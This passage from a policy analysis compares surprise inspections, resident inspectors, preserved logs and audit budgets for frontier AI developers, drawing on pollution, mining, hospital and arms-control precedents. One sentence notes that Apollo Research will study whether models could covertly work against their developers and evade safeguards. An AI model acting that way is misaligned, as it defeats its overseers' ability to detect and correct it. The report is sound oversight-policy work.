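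Random timing lowers the chance of detecting short accidental lapses by half a percentage point. It raises the chance of detecting planned ones from zero to about one in ten, which is still low. An accidental lapse that never ends takes an average of 20 months to find with random visits (12 ÷ 0.6), compared with 14 months with yearly visits on fixed dates, because random visits sometimes bunch together and then leave a long gap. In 37 percent of years, there would be no visit.

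A law could prevent years without a visit by having the inspector draw one random date in each calendar year. But a developer visited in March would know that no other visit would come before January. Random visits therefore work better as an addition to a scheduled audit than as a replacement for it.

The 60 percent detection rate may also differ for surprise visits. Staff have no time to tidy up beforehand, which should help the inspector, but the people who could explain the records may be away. If inspectors noticed the lapse on only 40 percent of surprise visits, the chance of catching it would drop from 9.5 percent to about 6.5 percent.

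### Whether people game a known schedule

The clearest measurement comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites sample on only one day in six, which costs about half as much as daily sampling, and it publishes the sampling calendar before each year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

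Particulate pollution around sites that sampled only on some days was 1.6 percent lower on those days than on the others. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared when a site's monitor was retired, so the sampling schedule is the most likely cause.

Though small on average, the gap was more than 7 percent when a county was close to breaking the federal limit and almost zero when its air had recently been clean. Local governments, which face penalties if their county breaks the limit, seem to have contributed to the gap. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks residents to cut pollution, on days when the monitors were running.

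An AI developer would face similar pressure when a model's test results came close to a danger threshold in its framework, or when a release was late. The comparison is loose, because a yearly audit is much rarer than a sample every six days, and Zou inferred the behavior from its timing without observing it directly. But the study suggests that a developer with nothing to hide most of the time could still behave differently for the auditor in the months that matter most.

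Organizations that run their own monitors can switch them off at convenient moments. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American air monitors and found signs of strategic shutdowns at clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI auditor should therefore investigate any unexplained gap in a log, even if the entries on either side look fine.

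#### The Upper Big Branch mine

Keeping an inspection date secret isn't enough if staff can warn their colleagues before the inspector reaches them. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal law already prohibited advance notice of mine inspections, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration found that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had regularly given it. When inspectors reached the property, staff on the surface told the crews underground, who could then fix or hide hazards. Managers also changed the ventilation in the areas that inspectors planned to visit.

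The inspectors arrived at the gate unannounced, but the crews they had come to see were warned. According to MSHA, a crew could have an hour or more of warning, because it took inspectors that long to get from the gate to the working section.

The company also recorded some hazards only in an internal production and maintenance book, not in the official book that inspectors could read. For about four years before the explosion, miners made no safety complaints to the agency about underground conditions, although they could complain anonymously through a toll-free hotline. Some miners testified that managers had threatened their jobs.

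A jury convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings. The superintendent, Gary May, admitted conspiring to give advance notice of inspections, falsify record books and alter the ventilation before inspectors went underground, according to the US Department of Labor.

MSHA changed its methods after the disaster. Inspectors took control of the phone lines at four mines in Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia before anyone could warn of their arrival, International Coal News reported. The Press Herald counted 28 citations for advance notice within months of the explosion. Two years later, the head of the agency said advance notice was still too common.

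As the mine example shows, a surprise inspection works only if the inspector sees the evidence before staff, once warned, have time to change it. A miner can hang a ventilation curtain in minutes, but rebuilding a neglected safety program takes months, so a few hours' warning does little to hide the neglect from an inspector who is looking for it.

#### Hospitals and the case against surprise

That distinction may explain why the best experiment on surprise inspections found no benefit. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited every public hospital in Denmark to take part in a trial. They randomly assigned the 23 that agreed, 12 to unannounced accreditation visits and 11 to announced ones. Surveyors found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators, according to AHRQ PSNet (2017).

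With only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Hospitals may also be unable to improve their procedures much in the weeks before an announced visit, in which case the announced group would have gained little from the warning.

Other evidence suggests that hospitals prepare for inspections, at least on some measures. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital over several years and found that its performance rose steeply before the accreditation survey and fell immediately afterwards. The study recommended unannounced surveys as a possible remedy. The main American accreditor has made unannounced visits since 2006, and Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for all hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment*, which gives 48 hours as an example of short notice.

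For AI audits, this suggests reserving unannounced inspections for things that staff can change quickly, such as whether a monitoring tool is running, who can copy a model's weights, and whether engineers wait for approval before starting a risky test. Auditors lose little by scheduling a visit to check whether the head of safety has enough authority or whether the board reads incident reports.

### Obstacles inside an AI company

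An unannounced visit to an AI developer's offices shows an inspector little of the technical work, because the offices contain mostly desks. In a mine, by contrast, an inspector can look at the roof, measure the dust and test the air on site.

Test results, approvals and records of training runs sit in logs and shared files, often on a cloud provider's computers in another state. An inspector who arrives unannounced at the head office may not gain any better access to these records. Logs can still show a lapse after it has ended, but the company's own systems write them, and the company decides what they record.

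**Accounts and a guide.** To read the logs, an inspector needs a login, permission for each system and usually a company laptop. The inspector also needs someone to explain the files, since every company names and organizes its work differently. Setting this up takes time. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and the company announced 33 days later that the first team had started to get access. An inspector who had to request accounts on arrival would therefore warn the company before being able to read the logs.

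The engineer who ran a test may be working from home in another time zone. An inspector can interview remote staff by video, but cannot approach them in person before they have talked to each other. MSHA's method of taking over the phone lines has no practical equivalent here, because blocking a software company's messaging systems would stop its work, including monitoring for intruders and misbehaving models.

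A company may replace a model within days of an inspection. Unless it stores a copy of each important version, two visits a few months apart will examine different versions, and nobody can tell whether the company improved or merely changed models.

**Security.** Companies train staff to refuse strangers who demand urgent access to sensitive systems, because thieves use this tactic. A surprise inspector therefore needs some way to prove their identity within minutes, such as a check against a list of named inspectors the company has already vetted. Each person with broad access is also another target for model thieves.

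In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that both developers and evaluators need privacy. A developer that knows an evaluator's questions in advance can prepare for them.

Organizations can manage the risk to trade secrets, though doing so makes the inspection somewhat less effective. METR, the nonprofit whose staff investigated the Hugging Face breach, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organization (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to show an auditor directly. This protects the company, but the auditor then has to trust the system's output.

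Most of these obstacles arise when a company first arranges inspectors' access on the day of the visit. A company can vet inspectors, issue laptops and set up accounts months earlier, so that everything is ready when an inspection happens. But advance preparation cannot fix the shortage of people who would understand the technical work they were inspecting.

### What US law lets officials do

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business had turned away an OSHA inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court made the warrant easy to get. The agency does not have to suspect a violation if it can show that it picked the business under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria,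 and a judge can issue the warrant without telling the business first.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court let mine inspectors enter without a warrant. Mining was dangerous and already heavily regulated. The law also specified how often mines would be inspected and which standards applied, and it required inspectors who were refused entry to go to court rather than force their way in. The Court reasoned that a law this specific protects a business from arbitrary searches much as a warrant does.

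For now, frontier AI probably resembles the plumbing business more than a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated in this sense (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and declined to add hotels. Legislators could regulate AI developers much more closely, but a court might not add to that list an industry that has had rules for only a few years and wrote most of them itself.

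Officials who needed a warrant could still arrive unannounced, because a judge can issue one without telling the developer, though getting it might take a day. *Patel* matters more for demands for records. The Court held that officials cannot punish a business for refusing such a demand until it has had a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A developer could use that right to turn a request due the same afternoon into a court case lasting weeks. A law could limit the harm from this delay by requiring the developer to preserve the records while the court decides.

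The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so a private auditor can enter without a warrant if the developer has agreed to it by contract. Illinois law neither requires nor forbids unannounced visits, so an audit contract there could allow them today, but a developer that chooses its own auditor has little reason to offer them.

### Short notice in arms control and medical devices

Three older regimes have dealt with inspected parties that have secrets to protect.

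| Regime | Who inspects | Notice | What protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, Additional Protocol | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 24 hours; usually 2 hours for other places on a site where inspectors are already working | Managed access |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | International team, at another country's request | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Managed access; a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection |
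| EU medical devices | Private certifier that the manufacturer hires | None | The certifier's duty of confidentiality |

Under managed access, the host may cover equipment, log off computers or restrict which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address their concerns another way.

The IAEA's two-hour rule would suit an AI audit well. An auditor who is already on site, with working accounts and a guide, could ask to see a project that was not on the agenda and get access the same morning. The developer would know about the visit in advance, but not about that request. The 24-hour rule works in nuclear inspection partly because uranium leaves microscopic traces that inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces, and these are hard to remove completely in a day. AI developers would need to keep records that are just as hard to erase.

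Delay weakens the challenge inspection. Any member country can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but the host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the disputed site. Including the minimum notice, the total wait can reach five days. The treaty partly makes up for this by letting inspectors watch vehicles leaving the site while they wait. An AI law could similarly ban the deletion of logs as soon as notice goes out.

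No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one has to accuse another in front of every other member, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. A power that depends on an accusation can easily go unused, and choosing inspections by random draw avoids the need for one.

The EU's medical device rules are the closest parallel to Illinois, because manufacturers pay private certifiers to audit them. The rules on unannounced audits followed a scandal at Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while its certifier visited on dates announced in advance. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years, each lasting at least a day and involving at least two auditors. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made them compulsory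 at least once every five years. The certifier must keep its plan for these visits from the manufacturer, and at each visit must test a sample of finished devices or of what is coming off the production line.

The 2013 recommendation also called for manufacturers whose auditors would need a visa to sign an invitation in advance, with the dates left blank. A frontier developer could similarly issue accounts that stay dormant until the auditor activates them.

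With a surprise audit only every five years, a manufacturer might reasonably ignore the risk in any one month. If inspectors notice 60 percent of the lapses under way when they visit, random visits at that rate would catch about 2 percent of two-month lapses. European regulators can still rely on yearly scheduled audits, and on doctors and patients who notice a faulty implant, but few outsiders would notice if an AI developer skipped an internal safety test.

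### Substitutes for arriving unannounced

Because much of the evidence is in records, a developer may not be able to predict what an inspector will see, even when it knows the inspector is coming.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice access | Whether controls exist that would take days or weeks to build | Settings that staff can change in minutes |
| Resident inspectors | Daily habits, and how managers settle disputes about safety | Projects outside their access |
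| Preserved records, sampled at random | Lapses that have already ended | Events that nobody logged, or logged falsely |
| Surprise request for data | Whether a record exists and how fast the company can find it | Whether the record is accurate |

#### Resident inspectors

The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, usually at least two to a site. Its regulations require the plant's owner to give them a free office and, once they have met the security and safety requirements, the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to.

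A ban on advance warning of inspections failed at the Upper Big Branch mine, where inspectors came from far away. Such a ban is easier to keep when inspectors are based on site, since they can enter the control room at three in the morning without anyone at the gate noticing an unfamiliar car. Resident inspectors also learn what a normal day looks like, which visitors have to guess.

Inspectors stationed at a nuclear plant may come to see it as the operator does. The NRC limits this risk by moving them to another site after some years and by sending specialist teams from its regional offices to inspect the same plant.

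Resident inspectors would cost little in an industry with only a few large developers, but finding them would be harder. They would have to keep up with AI systems that change every few months, whereas the NRC can train an engineer on a reactor design that will stay much the same for decades.

#### Records preserved in advance

Auditors can inspect past work without the developer knowing in advance which days they will check, by sampling old records at random. Suppose a developer keeps a year of monitoring logs and an auditor picks ten days at random. A 60-day lapse covers about 16 percent of the year. If the auditor notices the problem in 60 percent of the affected logs, the chance of catching the lapse is 1 − (1 − 0.6 × 60/365)^10, or about 65 percent. A random visit without access to old logs would catch it 9.5 percent of the time.

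The calculation assumes that each day's log gives the auditor an independent chance of finding the problem. An auditor who doesn't understand what the log should contain could miss the problem on all ten days, so the true chance of finding it would often be lower. The method still has a large advantage, because the developer doesn't know which days the auditor will choose and has to keep every day's log in order.

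Inspecting the logs of a randomly drawn day works only if nobody can alter them unnoticed after the draw. Every night, a developer could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of that day's log, a short code calculated from the file. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the file. If the auditor later asks for the log from 14 March, its fingerprint must match the one the outside body received that night.

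The fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed since the fingerprint was recorded. Upper Big Branch's official books would have passed this test because they gave a false picture from the start. To detect such falsification, an auditor still needs records that the developer does not control, such as the cloud provider's bills for computing time.

#### Surprise requests for data

An official or auditor can also ask remotely for one specific record, such as the full test results for the model that most recently finished training, and set a deadline of a few hours. A company that ran the tests should be able to find the file in that time. If it needs a week, either its record-keeping is poor or the file did not exist when the request arrived.

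These requests interrupt only a few people, so an auditor could make them on random dates throughout the year. The auditor would also learn each company's normal response time and could then notice an unusually slow answer. A quick answer proves less, since a company could quickly give a false one. The requests work best alongside the nightly fingerprints, which would show whether a file existed before the auditor asked for it.

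### Whether resident inspection is feasible now

Brundage and colleagues place surprise visits in their highest assurance level, which they consider infeasible today. They want the leading companies to run pilots so that the methods mature before anyone needs them. They judge the level infeasible as a whole, so an auditor with a working account might still be able to arrive unannounced and check whether a monitor is running. Such a visit would catch carelessness, but not a company determined to deceive.

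Some advocates of a US-Chinese agreement to slow AI development are much more optimistic, arguing that inspectors could see most of what a company does without any new technology. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and save the logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors would have desks in the building and read-only access to those records, which they would search for anything suspicious with the help of AI tools. These advocates think it would be extremely difficult to hide a large training run from such inspectors.

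The argument is persuasive for large training runs, which use too much computing power and involve too many people to leave no trace. It is weaker on subtler questions, such as whether a company tested a model properly before relying on it, because inspectors would have to interpret the records as well as obtain them. Inspectors would also have to know that a site exists, and a government could classify its own AI projects and keep inspectors out.

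#### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both sides had little practical experience to go on when they wrote, but some became available in 2026. From February, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot that METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by agreeing to let outsiders work inside their companies, which both call embedded evaluation.

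| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or agreed | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What each agreed assessment needs |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Set separately for each assessment |
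| Publication | No company veto on findings about risk; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | For Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but not of a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has promised employee-level access only to METR so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. METR's team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

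Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what the company and evaluators understand about its systems. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Scale is another difficulty. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents and a small team will spend most of its time keeping up. His objection applies equally to the plan for inspectors who read everything the company records.

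Access at OpenAI is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Apollo has six people at the company for four months and will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

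Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor, but it weakens one of the main advantages of being on site, which is hearing things that aren't in any record.

#### What eleven weeks of access produced

A separate METR project gives the best idea so far of how much time such work takes. To measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and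 October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR reported that its understanding of what might slow future progress changed several times during its work. An inspector who arrived without notice and left the next evening would have had only the first of those impressions. Unannounced inspections suit yes-or-no questions that someone can check in an afternoon, but questions like this one require a longer stay.

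Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says the nonprofit could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a serious reason not to publish the evidence but a weaker one for withholding it from a government inspector with a duty of secrecy, though no such inspector exists.

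#### Independence and a legal footing

Who should pay embedded evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for its evaluation work, though it says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR uses its own funds and takes none from AI companies, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent" and have no other significant business with the developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

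Both companies invited their evaluators, so these visits cannot show how a developer would treat inspectors it had not invited. They do show that a developer can give outsiders accounts, desks and sensitive records within weeks when it wants to, which removes much of the practical case against resident inspectors. To turn the arrangement into inspection, a law would have to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, stop the developer from ending the visit, and let residents open records outside an agreed list of topics. The NRC's rules already do all of this for nuclear plants, and Congress could apply the same terms to the few AI companies large enough to need them.

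## Dividing inspectors' time between routine visits, complaints and random checks

Routine audits, complaint visits, incident reviews and surprise checks all need the same scarce inspectors, so more time on one leaves less for the others. Older regulators face the same choice, with far more sites than they can visit. Two of them scheduled some inspections at random, and researchers used the results to measure which inspections do the most good.

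### Choosing by judgment or by rule

Inspectors who choose their own targets can use what they know about each site, but they can also neglect a site for bad reasons, such as laziness or a bribe. A quota or a random draw prevents such neglect but also keeps inspectors from using what they know.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compared leaving inspections to the regulator's judgment with adding visits that it could not target. According to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field experiments, the study covered 960 heavily polluting plants in Gujarat between 2009 and 2011. The state regulator went on inspecting 479 of them as it saw fit. The other 481 also received enough extra visits to reach the official minimum. Each had one guaranteed visit in the first quarter of the year and a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter,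 or about three a year on average.

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with an environmental regulator in India, in which some plants received extra inspections assigned at random. Inspections of these plants more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly, probably because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers fitted a model to these results and estimated that inspections the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

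The finding is an argument against spreading visits evenly, but a weaker one for leaving everything to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

In the United States, OSHA used a formula instead of judgment to choose workplaces for inspection. The national program that Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied ranked workplaces by their injury records. Each year it put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next highest on a secondary list. Serious injuries averaged 12.8 per 100 full-time workers on the primary list and 7.0 on the secondary list, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. Each local office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many names at random from the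 list. For 2001 to 2010, this produced 6,977 cases in which OSHA assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,164 comparable cases in which it did not.

On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 percent. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, puts more weight on the analysis the researchers specified in advance, which found a 4 percent drop and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That estimate is conservative because OSHA inspected 24 percent of the comparison workplaces within three years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even at the smaller estimate of 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, preventing an injury cost about $4,250.

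Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They estimated that sending the same number of inspectors to those workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did. Targeting the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries did nearly as well. The gains were similar when they trained their models only on data that OSHA would have had at the time.

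Old injury records are a poor guide to which workplaces to inspect because conditions change. OSHA's 2008 inspection list, for example, relied on injuries from 2006. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) adds that the workplace with the worst record may not be the one that will improve most after a visit. Choosing the right workplaces matters a great deal to OSHA and its state partners because they inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year.

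### What changes with six companies

A frontier AI regulator would oversee perhaps five to ten developers and could visit all of them every year. It would have to decide how many days to spend on each company and which models, teams and months to examine, whereas Gujarat's regulator and OSHA had to choose which companies to visit.

An AI audit body would also have too little data for OSHA-style predictions. Suppose one developer has a serious lapse in 40 percent of its audits and another in 20 percent. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 80 audits of each to tell them apart. At two audits a year, that would take 40 years, and the models and managers would change many times in that period. Statistical targeting might still help inside a company, where an auditor could train software on thousands of approvals and access requests to flag unusual ones.

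The regulator would therefore have to rely mostly on judgment, and inspectors who visit the same six companies every year should have better information than Gujarat's did. They would also be easier to influence. A regulator with thousands of plants has little reason to care about any one of them, whereas each frontier developer would be a sixth of this regulator's work and could be a future employer of its staff. So the case for keeping some random checks is stronger here than in Gujarat. Random checks would also give the regulator results to compare with those from the inspections it chooses itself.

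### A worked budget

All the figures in this example are invented. A regulator oversees six developers and has 24 inspectors. After leave, training and paperwork, each inspector has 200 days a year for inspection work, which gives the regulator 4,800 days in total.

| Work | Number | Days each | Total days | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine audits | 12 | 200 | 2,400 | 50% |
| Reading and sorting complaints | 30 | 5 | 150 | 3% |
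| Visits that follow from complaints | 10 | 60 | 600 | 13% |
| Incident reviews | 6 | 150 | 900 | 19% |
| Random checks | 12 | 30 | 360 | 8% |
| Reserve | | | 390 | 8% |

A 200-day audit takes five people eight weeks, and each developer gets two a year. The total comes to 800 days per developer, which is modest. The six METR staff now working inside Anthropic would provide 1,200 days a year at 200 working days each, and one critic thinks six people are too few.

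In this example, each complaint takes five days to sort and a third lead to a 60-day visit, so a complaint takes 25 days on average. The reserve can absorb 15 extra complaints. After that, every eight complaints mean one fewer routine audit.

If complaints tripled to 90 and visits to 30, perhaps because an accident at one company prompted people at the others to speak up, complaint work would rise from 750 days to 2,250. The extra 1,500 days would exceed the reserve by 1,110, and the regulator would have to cancel six of its 12 routine audits. Even if it canceled all the random checks first, which would free 360 days, it would still have to cancel four audits.

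The reserve also cannot supply many inspectors at once, because it is equal to about two working all year. An incident review that has to finish within a month needs nine of the 24 inspectors.

### Ways to absorb a surge

The regulator could prepare for such a year in several ways, and each moves the shortage somewhere else.

| Remedy | Effect when complaints triple | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
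| Protect two audits a year per developer | All 12 audits go ahead | The 1,110 days must come from incident reviews and random checks, which total only 1,260 |
| Protect one audit a year per developer | Six audits go ahead, and everything else fits with 90 days to spare | Each developer goes longer between full audits |
| Separate complaints team of four | Audits and reviews are untouched | The team has 800 days for 2,250 days of work, a backlog of about 22 months |
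| Surge contracts with outside assessors | All the work goes ahead | Needs the equivalent of five or six qualified people at short notice |
| Higher fees on developers | Pays for more staff in later years | Hiring and training take too long to help this year |

A protected minimum works best if lawmakers set it below the normal schedule. If the law guarantees every planned audit, a surge in complaints displaces nearly all the incident reviews and random checks. If it guarantees only one of the two audits planned each year, the regulator can use the other's 1,200 days as a second reserve. The law should also protect a few of the random checks, since they are the easiest to drop without anyone objecting.

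A separate complaints team protects the auditors from interruption and can become good at keeping reporters' names secret. But with a separate team of four, many reporters would wait more than a year, and some complaints concern a release that is days away. Having a small permanent team sort complaints, and drawing inspectors for visits from the whole staff, avoids most of this delay. Sorting 90 complaints takes 450 days of staff time, or a year's work for a little over two people.

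The regulator can also fold some complaint visits into audits that are already due, as OSHA sometimes does. If it could do this for a third of the 30 visits without adding inspector days to those audits, it would save 600 days and cancel three audits instead of six.

Surge contracts, which bring in outside inspectors when demand rises sharply, create a conflict of interest because the few firms able to help probably already work for the developers. The regulator would need to vet contractors and arrange their access in advance, and bar each firm from inspecting its own clients.

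Fees are a good way to fund the permanent part of the budget. At METR's rates for technical staff, $200,000 to $340,000 a year, 24 inspectors would cost $4.8 million to $8.2 million before overheads, or $0.8 million to $1.4 million for each of the six developers. Lawmakers should not tie the fee to the number of complaints or incidents, because that would give companies another reason to keep their staff quiet.

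Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if inspectors still run out of time. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let a developer release a model anyway if the evaluator missed the deadline. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the evaluator is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Developers reasonably worry about open-ended delays, but a single extension of fixed length would address most of that concern.

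### Who could do the work in 2026

No country has a team like the one in the example. Three public bodies come closest.

| Body | Staff | Budget | What it can require of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10 million a year, about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Nothing; testing is voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than three times CAISI's | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Nothing; it has no regulatory powers |
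| EU AI Office | More than 140, of whom 36 evaluate frontier models; 38 more joining | | Documents, access to models, interviews with staff |

#### United States

The Commerce Department's CAISI tests frontier models and would be the natural place for federal inspectors. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center, recently renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds $5 million a year from a $10 million loan spread over two years, and puts the British budget at almost six times that $15 million total. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers $15 million too little for the center's existing tasks. Paying the 24 inspectors in the example would take between half and four-fifths of the $10 million appropriation.

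CAISI may get more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. But money is only part of the problem. CAISI's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* uses a fast-track hiring power reserved for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates." Khan, discussing a budget of $100 million, similarly argues that running tests is fairly cheap and that the harder part is getting experts whom industry also wants and computers cleared for classified work.

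#### European Union

The AI Office has grown since late 2025. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports an official count of more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff in July 2026. The figures of 36 and over 40 may cover slightly different groups. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office's scientific panel has 60 independent experts.

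Thirty-six people is 50% more than the hypothetical team, but they have more companies to cover and no routine audits to organize their year around. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In the meantime, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). This kind of targeting worked in Gujarat, and here the regulator can pick its targets without a statistical model.

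#### Private auditors

There is no official count of qualified private auditors because no US law yet licenses them. Khan writes that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today." The few evaluators already working with the labs have mostly tested models rather than checked compliance.

The audits would need few people. At 200 days of work each, one audit a year for six developers would occupy six people full-time, and the half-yearly IVO reports in the federal bill would occupy 12 if each took as long. Illinois needs its auditors by 2028. Finding a dozen capable people by then looks feasible, but it will be harder to find a dozen who do not depend on the developers for their income.

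### Government inspectors or private auditors

Governments usually license private assessors because officials can't do all the checks themselves. The US government does this for cloud computing, where accredited firms check far more services than officials could. Khan argues that this reason is weak with about five frontier developers. He also argues that a government team might be faster to set up than a licensed industry, because nobody would have to write licensing rules, accredit firms or wait for a market to form.

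A private evaluator can offer a market salary and have someone start next month, while a public agency hires more slowly and has to work within its pay scales. Khan notes that special hiring powers speed up recruitment but do not close the pay gap. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress he wants experts to come for "tours of duty," which would help because people accept lower pay for two years than for a career. But an inspector who expects to return to a lab has a reason to go easy on it. Khan would require cooling-off periods and recusal rules.

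The evidence on skill is more encouraging for governments than the pay figures are. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI has strong staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, so the difference probably comes from money and staff numbers. Governments also hold classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private auditor has, though Khan warns that sharing it with evaluators requires clearances and agreements between agencies that mostly don't exist yet.

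Each kind of inspector faces a different pressure on its independence. A private auditor depends on the company it audits. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

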